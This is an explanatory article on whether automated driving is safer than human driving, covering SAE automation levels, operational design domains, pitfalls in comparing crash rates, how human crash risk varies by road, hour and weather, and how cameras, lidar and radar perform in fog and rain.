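# Where automated driving is safer than human driving, and where it is not

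## Operating conditions, levels of automation and how crash rates are compared

Automated driving uses sensors and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. It ranges from cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead to taxis that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Developers promise fewer crashes because software does not drink, text or doze off. Critics point to cars that stop in traffic or misjudge scenes that most people would find easy. Both can be right, because any car's chance of crashing depends on the road, the hour and the weather. A fair comparison therefore has to look at human drivers in the same conditions as the automated car and count crashes the same way for both.

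### Levels of automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels by how the human and the system divide the driving. At Level 0, a human does all the driving, even if emergency braking briefly activates. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system is a driver-assistance system that does both while the human watches the road and corrects any mistake.

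From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is switched on, and the standard calls it an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must take over on request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4, no human needs to take over because the system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop, but it drives only in specified conditions. At Level 5, those restrictions no longer apply, and the system can drive wherever a human could.

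A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 2 on a city street and at Level 3 in a freeway traffic jam. It also describes the role the designers gave the human, which may differ from what the human does. SAE International points out that someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Crash rates at Level 2 reflect the person and the system together, so a low rate is no evidence that the system could drive safely alone.

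### The operational design domain

The stated conditions are the system's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, places, speeds, hours and weather its engineers built it for. A domain can be very narrow, as in one of SAE's examples, a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has one of the broad ones. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers its service in California:

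- Roads: freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways.
- Speeds and hours: all speed limits, at any time of day or night.
- Weather: all rain and fog, but no driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. The cars tend to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier.
- Area: parts of northern and southern California, spread over 18 counties by the count of Electrek (2026), from Sonoma and Sacramento down to San Diego.

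The company drafts this description and two state agencies act on it. According to Huneycutt (2026), *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and must be satisfied that they pose no unreasonable risk. The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may charge fares, mainly by reviewing its passenger safety plan. Neither step requires a measured crash rate for fog, rural roads or any other single item on the list. The European Union writes the limits into law more tightly. Its weather limits are part of the approval that a vehicle type needs before it can go on the road, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

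The area where a company is allowed to operate can also be much larger than the area it serves. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that when California approved the larger area in August 2026, Waymo said it would expand gradually. Even inside its service area, Waymo can restrict its cars at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather. Crash statistics come only from the miles the cars drove, so an ODD is a poor guide to which places and conditions the evidence covers.

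### What happens at the edge

An automated car will eventually meet something it cannot handle, such as a failed sensor, a flooded street or snow. A minimal risk manoeuvre then brings it to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3 the human may have to perform the manoeuvre, but a Level 4 vehicle must do it alone, by leaving the traffic lanes, returning to a depot or stopping where it is.

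Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes how its software chooses where a car stops. The software bases the choice on open kerb space, nearby road users, the type of road on its map, parking laws and the likely effect on traffic. It uses the same method for ordinary drop-offs.

A car that has stopped in a "minimal risk condition" can still be a hazard. San Diego's transit agency protested against Waymo's expansion because stalled cars could block buses and trolley tracks, and it cited the San Francisco power outage of December 2025. Crash rates capture only part of this hazard. Waymo counts a crash when another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but it excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not count untouched vehicles either. The comparison would therefore leave out a collision between two drivers swerving around a stalled robotaxi, or a delay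 to an ambulance blocked by one.

A car can often avoid a long stop by getting remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives advice while the onboard system keeps driving. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops before an object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. If the person steers or brakes from a distance, that is remote driving, which SAE does not count as automation.

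A fleet's crash rate reflects both the cars and the people who assist them remotely, so it may not apply to a company with a different arrangement. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, with a typical one-way signal delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad, according to its *Advice not control* (2026). The agents do not steer, and only a US-based response team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Other companies work differently. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven US operators and found a "patchwork of safety practices".

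### Exposure, crash rates and rate ratios

A count of crashes means little without the amount of driving behind it. That amount is the exposure, usually a number of vehicle miles. Divide the crashes by the miles, multiply by a million, and the result is the crash rate per million miles. The human benchmark is the same figure for human drivers on comparable roads, and the two together give the rate ratio:

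rate ratio = crash rate of the automated fleet ÷ human benchmark

A ratio of 1 means the fleet's crash rate equals the benchmark, 0.5 means the fleet has half as many crashes per mile, and 2 means it has twice as many. For example, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles through June 2026, against a benchmark of 3.77. That is a ratio of 0.18, or 82% fewer crashes per mile.

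Miles between crashes is the inverse of crashes per mile, and it is easy to misread. Suppose one system goes 1,000,000 miles between crashes where humans go 750,000, and another goes 500,000 where humans go 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than humans do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than humans and the second has 50% fewer.

The comparison also has to define a crash the same way for automated and human driving. US companies that run automated vehicles must report even minor contacts that cause damage, whereas human drivers often don't call the police. By a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If that is right, the true number of human injury crashes is about 1.47 times the number in police files (1 ÷ 0.68). Counting only more serious crashes, such as those that set off an airbag, reduces the difference between the two kinds of record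 but does not eliminate it.

### Crashed vehicles against crashed vehicles

A mismatch that is easier to miss arises when one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. There are also two crashed vehicles, or 1 per 100 miles. If an automated car travels 100 miles and collides with someone outside its fleet, the fleet's records show one crashed vehicle in 100 miles.

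The automated car did exactly as well as each human driver, but comparing its figure with the human rate of 0.5 crashes makes it look twice as dangerous. This is because the human miles include those of both cars in the collision, while the fleet's miles include only its own. Both rates should be measured in crashed vehicles per mile.

The error is nearly as large with real numbers. US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes in 2022, involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over about 3.2 trillion miles. That gives 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Published summaries often list only crashes. If an analyst compared an automated fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with human drivers' crashes per mile, a fleet that exactly matched human drivers would seem to crash almost 1.8 times as often as they do.

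Another common measure, injured people per mile, is flawed because it falls as a fleet grows, even if each car crashes as often as before. In a larger fleet, a larger share of crashes involve two of the fleet's own cars, so the same injuries are spread over more fleet miles.

### How the mix of roads can mislead

Comparing overall crash rates can lead to the wrong conclusion even when the units match. In an example with invented numbers, humans split their driving evenly between quiet roads and busy downtown streets, while an automated fleet does 90% of its driving on quiet roads.

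| | Quiet roads | Downtown streets | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human miles | 50 million | 50 million | 100 million |
| Human-driven vehicles in crashes | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Human rate per million miles | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Fleet miles | 9 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| Fleet vehicles in crashes | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Fleet rate per million miles | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Rate ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.47 |

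Overall, the fleet seems to have 53% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but it is no safer than they are on either quiet roads or downtown streets. The whole advantage comes from where it drives. Even if its crash rate were 20% higher than the human rate on both kinds of road, its overall rate would still be 0.56 times the human rate. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

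One correction is to compare each kind of road separately. Another is to reweight the human rate to match the fleet's mix of roads, which gives 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 1.4 and brings the ratio back to 1. Waymo does something similar. It leaves freeways out of its human benchmark and weights the rest by how many miles its cars drive in each part of a city. The adjustment matters because crash rates vary by location. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. An unadjusted county average can also make a fleet look less safe than it is, for example if its taxis work mostly downtown.

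Reweighting cannot correct for a condition if nobody has counted the human miles driven in it. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo's benchmark does not account for time of day because the mileage data it uses are annual averages. Weather raises a similar problem. If a company keeps its cars off the road during snowstorms, a fair benchmark would also exclude the humans' crashes and miles in snow.

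### What "humans remain safer here" can mean

People say automated driving is less safe than human driving in a given condition when the evidence is in any of three different states. The evidence supports this claim only when researchers have counted crashes per mile in that condition and found a higher rate for the automated system.

In other places the automated vehicle does not drive at all. Waymo keeps its driverless cars off roads with widespread snow, and California bars automated heavy trucks from local roads with limits of 25 mph or less unless they are on the way to their operational design domain. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* mentions wanting to keep trucks from detouring through sensitive areas such as residential neighborhoods. These restrictions do not show that humans drive more safely there. They may reflect a known weakness of the automated vehicle, ordinary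 caution or a dislike of heavy trucks.

Very often, nobody has measured the crash rate in a particular operating condition. Waymo's Californian domain includes rural roads, but their inclusion doesn't show how often its cars crash on them. The company also leaves freeways out of its published comparison, on the ground that its cars have driven too few miles there. A small number of miles provides very little evidence about a crash rate, even if no crashes occur. If humans have a certain kind of crash once in ten million miles, a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have about a 90% chance of driving its first million miles without one.

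The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the benchmark. The usual choice is the average driver, and the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or reading their phones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that impaired drivers cover 2% of all miles and crash 15 times as often per mile as sober ones. The average crash rate is then 1.28 times the sober rate (0.98 + 0.02 × 15). A system with a crash rate 10% below the average would therefore have a rate about 15% above that of sober drivers.

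Waymo defends using the average because it shows the effect on the roads as they are. That is reasonable for a regulator considering a whole city, but the stricter standard is more useful to a sober passenger choosing between a robotaxi and their own car. Waymo does compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard, but only for collision avoidance, not for crash rates on the road. Such a driver's crash rate can't be calculated because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Professional taxi drivers would be another sensible benchmark, but their public mileage data are also missing.

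### Which fleets drive where in December 2026

Driver-assistance systems operate wherever people drive their private cars, always with a human in charge. Driverless taxis stay within mapped service areas in cities. Waymo has the widest coverage in the United States. It was in 14 cities by September, including snowy Denver, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), and in October it announced nearly 250 more square miles, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Its published crash record covers only five areas (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta), with 271.3 million driverless miles through June. Tesla was still using safety drivers in August, according to Electrek. Self-driving trucks were only beginning to roll out in March, according to *Senator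 calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026). Europe has its first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb, and Waymo does not plan to open in Munich until late 2027.

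## Where and when human drivers crash

In 2024, people drove 3.29 trillion miles on US roads and 39,254 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. These figures are from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) report *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026). Police recorded about 6.18 million crashes that year, of which 1.68 million injured someone and one in 170 was fatal. The death rate fell to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026). For the first half of 2026, the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12, down 3.4% from a year earlier, but the council also counts deaths off public roads and deaths up to a year after the crash.

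That average combines human crash rates that can differ severalfold from one place or hour to the next. Deaths are the best-recorded measure of these differences, though a death rate reflects how severe crashes are as well as how often they happen.

### Freeways, city streets and rural roads

Freeways, the divided roads that cars enter only by ramps, are the safest roads per mile despite their speed. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, a Waymo study by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), used federal death counts for 2023 and found 2.7 times as many deaths per mile on surface streets, its term for all other roads. Freeways have no cross traffic, usually have a barrier between the two directions, and carry few pedestrians or cyclists. About 30% of US road deaths in 2024 happened in crashes at or near junctions and driveways.

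However, local roads had a much lower death rate than surface streets as a whole, so the danger must be mostly on the bigger streets. Urban arterials, the main roads that carry through traffic across a city, accounted for 39% of all US road deaths in 2024.

Rural roads accounted for 31% of the miles driven that year and 41% of the deaths, according to NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026). A vehicle left its lane or the road in 63% of rural deaths, compared with 36% of urban ones. Pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles made up 9% of rural deaths and 31% of urban ones. Of the drivers who died, 67% died at the scene in rural areas and 50% in urban areas, which suggests that rural crashes involve harder impacts, slower help or both. The rural death rate may therefore exaggerate how often rural drivers crash.

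The rural disadvantage has also shrunk. In 2015 the rural death rate was 2.4 times the urban one, and by 2024 it was 1.5 times, partly because urban roads had become 25% deadlier per mile. Older figures from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) split interstates, the main long-distance freeways, by setting:

| US roads | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
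| All roads | 1.10 | 2025 | NHTSA |
| Urban roads | 1.01 | 2024 | NHTSA |
| Rural roads | 1.56 | 2024 | NHTSA |
| Freeways | 0.59 | 2023 | Scanlon and colleagues |
| Surface streets | 1.60 | 2023 | Scanlon and colleagues |
| Local roads only | 0.94 | 2023 | Scanlon and colleagues |
| Urban interstates | 0.44 | 2014 | FHWA |
| Rural interstates | 0.77 | 2014 | FHWA |

Great Britain has a much lower death rate, roughly 0.5 per 100 million vehicle miles, but motorways are the safest roads there too. They carry about a fifth of the traffic but have well under a tenth of the deaths.

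Milder crashes are also less frequent per mile on freeways. In the five metropolitan areas that Scanlon and colleagues studied (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area), passenger cars were in injury crashes 1.7 to 2.8 times as often per mile on surface streets as on freeways. The range for fatal crashes was wider, from 1.2 to 5.3 times. A fleet's crash rate should therefore fall when it moves onto freeways, even if its driving doesn't improve.

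### From Boston to Memphis

In July 2026 Waymo released two studies of human crash rates by its own researchers. One of them, *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers the 50 most populous US urban areas. It combines the federal record of fatal crashes in 2023 with mileage from the Federal Highway Administration and from GPS data collected by INRIX, a traffic-data company. It counts passenger vehicles involved in fatal crashes per mile driven, so a car that kills a pedestrian counts the same as one whose driver dies.

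On average, the crash rate on surface streets was 2.3 times the freeway rate. Memphis had the highest overall rate, 7.5 times that of Boston, which had the lowest. On surface streets alone, Memphis's rate was 8.4 times Boston's, according to *Not All Miles are Equal*, Waymo's summary of the research. A national average would overstate the risk in Boston about threefold and understate it in Memphis by the same factor. A robotaxi fleet in Boston could therefore have twice the crash rate of the city's human drivers and still look safer than the national average.

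Freeway crash rates also vary by city. Scanlon and colleagues found that 2.4 cars were in injury crashes per million miles driven on Atlanta's freeways, compared with 0.7 on Phoenix's. They list road design, traffic density, speeds, weather, seat-belt use and drivers' ages among the possible reasons, but nobody has worked out how much each contributes in these cities. Local benchmarks are therefore useful for judging a fleet where it already drives, but much less useful for predicting how it would do elsewhere.

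### Late nights, weekends and darkness

More Americans die on the road between 6 pm and 6 am than in the other twelve hours (20,971 against 18,017 in 2024). Most driving happens by day, so the risk per mile must be higher at night, but annual mileage figures can't show how much higher.

*Do time of day and day of week matter*, Waymo's other July study, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used INRIX traffic volumes to divide the official mileage among the hours of the week. It covered 2023 crashes on surface streets in the counties that contain Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, with rates for crashes involving any injury, an airbag deployment, and a serious or fatal injury. Rates peaked between midnight and 3:59 am, at 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times at weekends.

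People drive only 1.5% of their miles in those four hours. At two to six times the average crash rate, those miles account for roughly 3% to 9% of crashes, so even a very dangerous time of night has little effect on the annual average. The danger matters far more to a taxi company with many late-night customers. Scanlon and colleagues calculated that humans who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's fleet would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population.

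That adjustment makes the human benchmark worse and so makes Waymo look better, and Waymo's staff did the calculation. The reasoning is sound, but the answer depends on INRIX's traffic volumes being right when the roads are nearly empty. If the GPS data missed some of the cars on the road at 3 am, the human crash rate at that hour would come out too high. The size of the night-time peak makes it unlikely that such an error explains all of it, and the study of 50 urban areas also found a large effect, with a fatal crash rate on weekend nights 6.2 times that of weekday daytime. (Waymo's own cars had lower injury and airbag crash rates than humans in every period examined, weekday afternoons included.)

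It is unclear how much of this is due to darkness. In 2024, 49% of deaths happened in the dark and 45% in daylight, but death rates can't be compared without a count of miles driven in the dark. Time of day is a poor substitute, since a commuter going home at 6 pm in December drives in the dark, as does someone leaving a bar at 2 am. In urban areas, 61% of the deaths in darkness happened on lit roads, perhaps only because cities light the roads where most people drive and walk.

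Roughly 680 pedestrians died in December 2025 and 460 in June, based on the monthly shares in NHTSA's early estimates. People are unlikely to walk that much more in December, so the longer nights are a plausible cause. Separating the effect of darkness from those of alcohol and fatigue would be very useful for assessing automated cars, because alcohol and fatigue don't affect software, but its cameras still need light.

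### Alcohol, speed, fatigue and distraction

Crashes in which at least one driver was over the US alcohol limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre accounted for 30% of road deaths in 2024. Speeding-related crashes accounted for 29%, distraction for 8.2% and drowsy driving for 1.6%. The categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added.

These shares also rest on different kinds of evidence. NHTSA has blood-alcohol tests for many drivers and estimates the rest. A crash counts as speeding-related if police charged a driver with speeding or an officer judged that speed was a factor, which includes driving under the limit but too fast for the conditions. Fatigue and distraction leave less evidence. There is no breath test for tiredness, a driver who was looking at a phone has reason not to admit it, and drivers who died can't be interviewed. The true shares for both are probably higher than the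 official ones.

Of the 41,912 passenger-vehicle drivers in fatal crashes in 2024, NHTSA classed 13,509 (32%) as alcohol-impaired, speeding or both. The other two thirds were not recorded as either. Many of them were hit by someone else, and some were distracted or tired, but a sober driver within the speed limit can still misjudge a gap or fail to see a pedestrian.

These percentages don't give a crash rate for sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober, but researchers have tried to estimate it. Scanlon and colleagues cite Noah Goodall (2021), who combined police data with recordings from instrumented cars. He estimated that "model" drivers, meaning sober, rested, attentive and cautious ones, crash at two thirds of the rate for all drivers. If that is right, an automated fleet with a crash rate 0.67 times that of all human drivers only matches a careful human,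 while a fleet with a ratio of 0.2 would be well below the careful human's rate.

The shares above are also shares of deaths, and minor crashes have a different mix of causes and types. On the freeways of the five metropolitan areas, rear-end and sideways collisions between vehicles made up at least two thirds of all police-reported crashes. They made up a much smaller share of fatal crashes, which far more often involved a vehicle running off the road, a pedestrian or an oncoming car. Pedestrians were involved in 1% or less of reported freeway crashes but in 9% to 21% of the fatal ones. A low rate of minor crashes, for a human or an automated driver, is therefore weak evidence about the rate of fatal ones.

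### Busy roads and empty roads

Heavy traffic gives drivers more chances to hit each other as they merge, change lanes or meet a sudden queue, and the usual result is a rear-end or side collision. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), a study of hard braking as a warning sign for crashes, describes an extreme example on a freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area. One ramp brings in fast traffic from another freeway and a second ramp, about 100 metres on, takes traffic off, so drivers joining and leaving have to cross each other's paths in that distance. The spot had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and cars braked hard there over 70 times as often as on the average Californian freeway.

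Congestion also slows traffic, which makes crashes less deadly. An empty road has fewer cars to hit, but a driver who hits something there may be going 70 mph. One would therefore expect more crashes but fewer deaths per crash as traffic thickens, until it hardly moves.

The pandemic was close to a natural experiment. INRIX (2022) found that people drove less in 2020 and that speeds rose significantly on interstates and arterials. From 2019 to 2020, the death rate per mile rose 28% in urban areas, which had been more congested, and 9% in rural areas. That fits the theory that congestion reduces deaths by slowing traffic, but emptier roads weren't the only change. Deaths per mile in urban crashes with a drunk driver rose 36% over the same period. The urban death rate was still 1.01 in 2024, compared with 0.88 in 2019, so the pandemic's effects did not fully reverse when traffic returned.

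Streets crowded with people have a different mix of crashes from streets crowded with cars. In Waymo's human benchmarks, San Francisco's rate of injury crashes is 3.4 times Phoenix's and its rate of serious-injury crashes is 3.9 times as high, but its rate of airbag crashes is only about 1.5 times as high. A likely explanation is that more of the people injured in San Francisco were walking or cycling. Hitting a person seldom sets off an airbag, and low speeds protect pedestrians and cyclists much less than they protect people inside cars.

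Crash rates for light, medium and heavy traffic on the same road would be useful, but the national statistics don't sort miles by traffic level.

### Rain, snow and ice

Official crash data are weakest on weather. In urban areas, 89% of traffic deaths in 2024 happened in clear or cloudy weather, 7% in rain and 1% in snow or sleet. In rural areas, the figures were 85%, 7% and 2%. The rest happened in other or unknown weather.

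These figures are shares of deaths, and nobody has the matching shares of miles, so they don't prove that bad weather is a minor problem. If 5% of urban miles are driven in rain, a 7% share of deaths means the death rate in rain is 1.4 times the average. If 10% of miles are driven in rain, the rate is 0.7 times the average. The published data don't show whether the rate is above or below average. The categories also describe precipitation, not road conditions, so a crash on black ice under a clear sky counts as clear weather.

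Drivers adapt to snow, and that complicates things further. They slow down and leave bigger gaps, but usually not enough to cancel out the loss of grip. The distance a car needs to brake to a stop, once the brakes are on, is roughly

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × grip × gravity)

where grip is about 0.7 on dry asphalt and perhaps 0.2 on packed snow. From 40 mph, that gives about 76 feet on the dry road and 267 feet on snow. A driver who cautiously slows to 30 mph still needs 150 feet, twice the dry distance, and would have to slow to about 21 mph to get back to 76. So a careful driver can be more likely than usual to hit the car in front and still hit it more gently. The chance of a crash goes up while the chance that the crash kills someone goes down.

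Many people adapt by staying at home, which is why risk per mile and total crashes can move in opposite directions. Take a city, with invented numbers, where people drive 10 million miles on a normal day and crash 3 times per million miles:

| | Normal day | Snowstorm, most stay home | Snowfall, most still drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 4 million | 8 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 3 | 6 | 6 |
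| Total crashes | 30 | 24 | 48 |

Snow doubles the risk per mile in both the big storm and the ordinary snowfall. Total crashes fall by a fifth in the big storm, because people drive less than half as much, but rise by 60% in the ordinary snowfall. A city official planning ambulance cover needs these totals, while anyone comparing a robotaxi with a human needs the risk per mile, preferably for people who drive in snowstorms, since they may have better tyres and more practice than those who stay home.

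Fewer people die on US roads in winter than in summer, but much of the difference comes from fewer people riding motorcycles, so the totals can mislead about how safe winter driving is. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* estimates 8,120 deaths from January to March 2025 and 10,055 from July to September. Motorcyclists were about 6% of the dead in January and 20% in July, and they account for around four fifths of the difference in deaths between those two months.

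Waymo says the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so neither its crash record nor its human benchmark is a guide to winter driving in Denver. Humans and robotaxis both drive in rain in all five areas, but the comparison doesn't separate wet miles from dry ones.

### Crashes and miles that nobody counts

An estimated 60% of crashes that only damage property are not reported to police, in addition to the 32% of injury crashes already mentioned. The true number of damage-only crashes would therefore be 2.5 times the recorded number. States set different damage thresholds for reporting, and California doesn't require police reports of damage-only crashes to go into its state database.

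Even severe injuries are not always reported to the police. Scanlon and colleagues cite a comparison of hospital and police records by San Francisco's public health department, published in 2017. Among people with severe injuries, 39% of vehicle occupants, 33% of cyclists and 28% of pedestrians were missing from the police reports. Waymo uses the national estimate to adjust its human benchmark upwards for unreported injury crashes, but makes no such adjustment for serious-injury or airbag crashes. If San Francisco's figures are typical, those two benchmarks understate how often humans crash, which makes the robotaxis look worse by comparison than they should.

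Under-reporting can also distort comparisons between conditions. Drunk drivers have a strong reason to leave before the police arrive, and officers may not have time to record minor crashes during a snowstorm. If minor crashes are missed more often at night or in snow, the recorded rates understate the risk in those conditions. Records of deaths are much more complete, because the federal system aims to include every death within 30 days of a crash on a public road. But deaths are rare, so a single city may have too few in a year to give a stable rate for one kind of road in the rain.

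The mileage figures are also uncertain. States estimate most mileage from traffic counts taken at sample locations over limited periods. For local roads and the smaller rural roads that feed them, FHWA says states use "a model or other means". Death rates for quiet roads are therefore less certain than those for freeways, even when deaths are well counted. GPS data have begun to show how mileage varies by hour, and could in principle be matched with weather records to estimate mileage in rain and snow, but they won't show which drivers had been drinking.

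## Laboratory and test-track evidence on rain, fog, snow and darkness

Nobody counts the miles that people drive in fog or on ice, so crash records can't show how automated cars compare with human drivers in those conditions. Researchers have instead filled chambers with fog, sprayed windscreens with water and sent dummies across dark test tracks. Most published experiments test either single sensors or the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, a Level 0 feature that acts only when a crash is imminent. The results help predict which conditions will be hard for an automated car and why, though a driverless taxi has more sensors than most of the cars tested.

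### How cameras, lidar and radar measure the road

A camera records the light that reaches it, as the eye does. It picks up the most detail, including colours, lettering and brake lights, but software has to estimate distances from the picture. Lidar (light detection and ranging) measures distance by sending out pulses of infrared laser light and timing their echoes. Many thousands of echoes make up a three-dimensional map of points. Radar uses radio waves in a similar way. It also measures how fast an object is approaching or moving away, because motion changes the frequency of the echo.

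*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews how cameras, lidar and radar fail. Cameras are sensitive to glare, bad weather and sudden changes of light. Rain, fog and surfaces that absorb laser light weaken lidar echoes. Radar works well in the dark and in most weather, but radio waves can bounce off several surfaces before they return, which creates "ghost" objects where the road is empty.

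The human eye has much the same weaknesses as a camera. People are good at recognising half-hidden objects but can look in only one direction at a time, while an automated car's sensors can cover every direction at once.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Human eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops on the lens distort the image | Weaker echoes, some false ones | Small loss, some false echoes | Less contrast, but wipers help |
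| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Range falls sharply | Almost no effect | Contrast fades with distance |
| Falling snow | Flakes hide objects | Flakes return false echoes | Little effect until snow covers the sensor | Flakes hide objects |
| Spray from other vehicles | Brief loss of view | Brief loss of range, false echoes | Little effect | Brief loss of view |
| Low sun | Parts of the image wash out | Some extra noise | No effect | Dazzle |
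| Darkness | Needs headlights or street lights | No loss | No loss | Needs headlights or street lights |

### Lidar in fog

The echo that a lidar receives from an object gets weaker with distance for two reasons. The reflected light spreads out, and fog scatters some of it on the way there and on the way back:

returned power ∝ reflectivity × e^(−2αR) ÷ R²

Here R is the distance to the object, and α, the extinction coefficient, is the rate at which fog removes light per metre. The factor of 2 accounts for the pulse crossing the fog twice. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a set of simulated driving scenes, uses α values of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06 for fogs with a visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Visibility is the distance at which an object's contrast drops to 5% of its clear-air value, so α is roughly 3 divided by the visibility.

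In fog with 100 metres of visibility, the echo from a car 50 metres ahead has only 5% of the power it would have in clear air, because the fog factor is e^(−2 × 0.03 × 50) = e^(−3). If visibility drops to 50 metres, the factor is e^(−6), or 0.25%.

Now suppose the lidar can just detect that car at 200 metres in clear air. Its range in fog is the distance R at which the echo is equally faint, which means solving R × e^(αR) = 200:

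| Visibility | α per metre | Echo from 50 m, relative to clear air | Maximum range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0 | 100% | 200 m |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 17% | 64 m |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 5% | 48 m |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 0.25% | 31 m |

A stronger laser helps little in dense fog. Quadrupling the power would double the range in clear air, to 400 metres, but would increase it only from 31 to 39 metres in the densest of these fogs.

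In daylight fog, a human driver has an advantage over lidar because light from the car ahead crosses the fog only once, while lidar's light must travel out and back. In the densest fog, the driver might just make out a large dark object at 50 metres, well beyond the hypothetical lidar's 31-metre range. At night this advantage shrinks, because light from the driver's headlights must also travel out and back, and the fog scatters some of it into the driver's eyes. The driver keeps the advantage for objects that emit their own light, such as tail lamps.

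Fog also produces false echoes. If the fog's echo is stronger than the car's, the sensor may record a phantom point in mid-air. The simulation in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) reproduces this effect. The car's faint echo may still be in the signal. In the dense artificial fog of *Fog-FWL* (2026), standard software, which looks for peaks in the returning light, discarded most of the echoes from objects. Software that analyses the whole signal may therefore recover some of the lost range, though it can't recover an echo too weak to stand out from the noise.

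*Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* lists several ways in which tests in artificial fog differ from real conditions: light travels a shorter distance through the fog, the droplets are often the wrong size, the chamber walls can disturb radar, and there is usually no mud or slush. Some researchers avoid part of the problem by working outdoors. For *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), they sprayed a test track with sprinklers, placed targets 10 to 112 metres away and compared the sprinkler drops with those in real rain.

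Measurements in natural fog suggest that lidar range can fall even further than in the table. *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) used lidar echoes from the fog to estimate how far the sensor could detect objects at each moment. In two recordings from real vehicles in heavy fog, the estimated range was about 17 to 19 metres. The fog had an α of 0.21 to 0.22, which corresponds to a visibility of about 14 metres.

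Rain usually does much less harm to lidar. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* gives an example in which light rain of 2 mm an hour cuts lidar visibility from 2 km to 1.2 km, still far more than a car needs. Heavier rain reduces visibility further, and water on the sensor's cover may do more harm than the drops in the air.

### Why radar works in fog but blurs shapes

Radar waves pass through fog almost undisturbed because they are much longer than the droplets are wide. Panwar et al. give a droplet size of about 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, while a 77 GHz car radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, at least a hundred times larger. Lidar's wavelength is about 1 to 1.5 thousandths of a millimetre, close to the size of the smaller droplets, so the droplets scatter its light strongly. Raindrops can be a few millimetres across, close to the radar's wavelength, which is why heavy rain can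 cause false radar alarms when fog does not.

The same long wavelength makes the picture coarse. The smallest angle that an antenna can resolve, in radians, is roughly

angle = wavelength ÷ antenna width

A radar antenna 10 cm wide can resolve angles of about 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees. At 50 metres, that angle covers 2 metres, so a pedestrian beside a parked car can appear as part of the car. To resolve a tenth of a degree, the antenna would have to be more than 2 metres wide. Imaging radars use many small antennas to sharpen the picture, and speed readings help to separate a walking person from a parked car. Radar still gives much less detail about shape than lidar or a camera.

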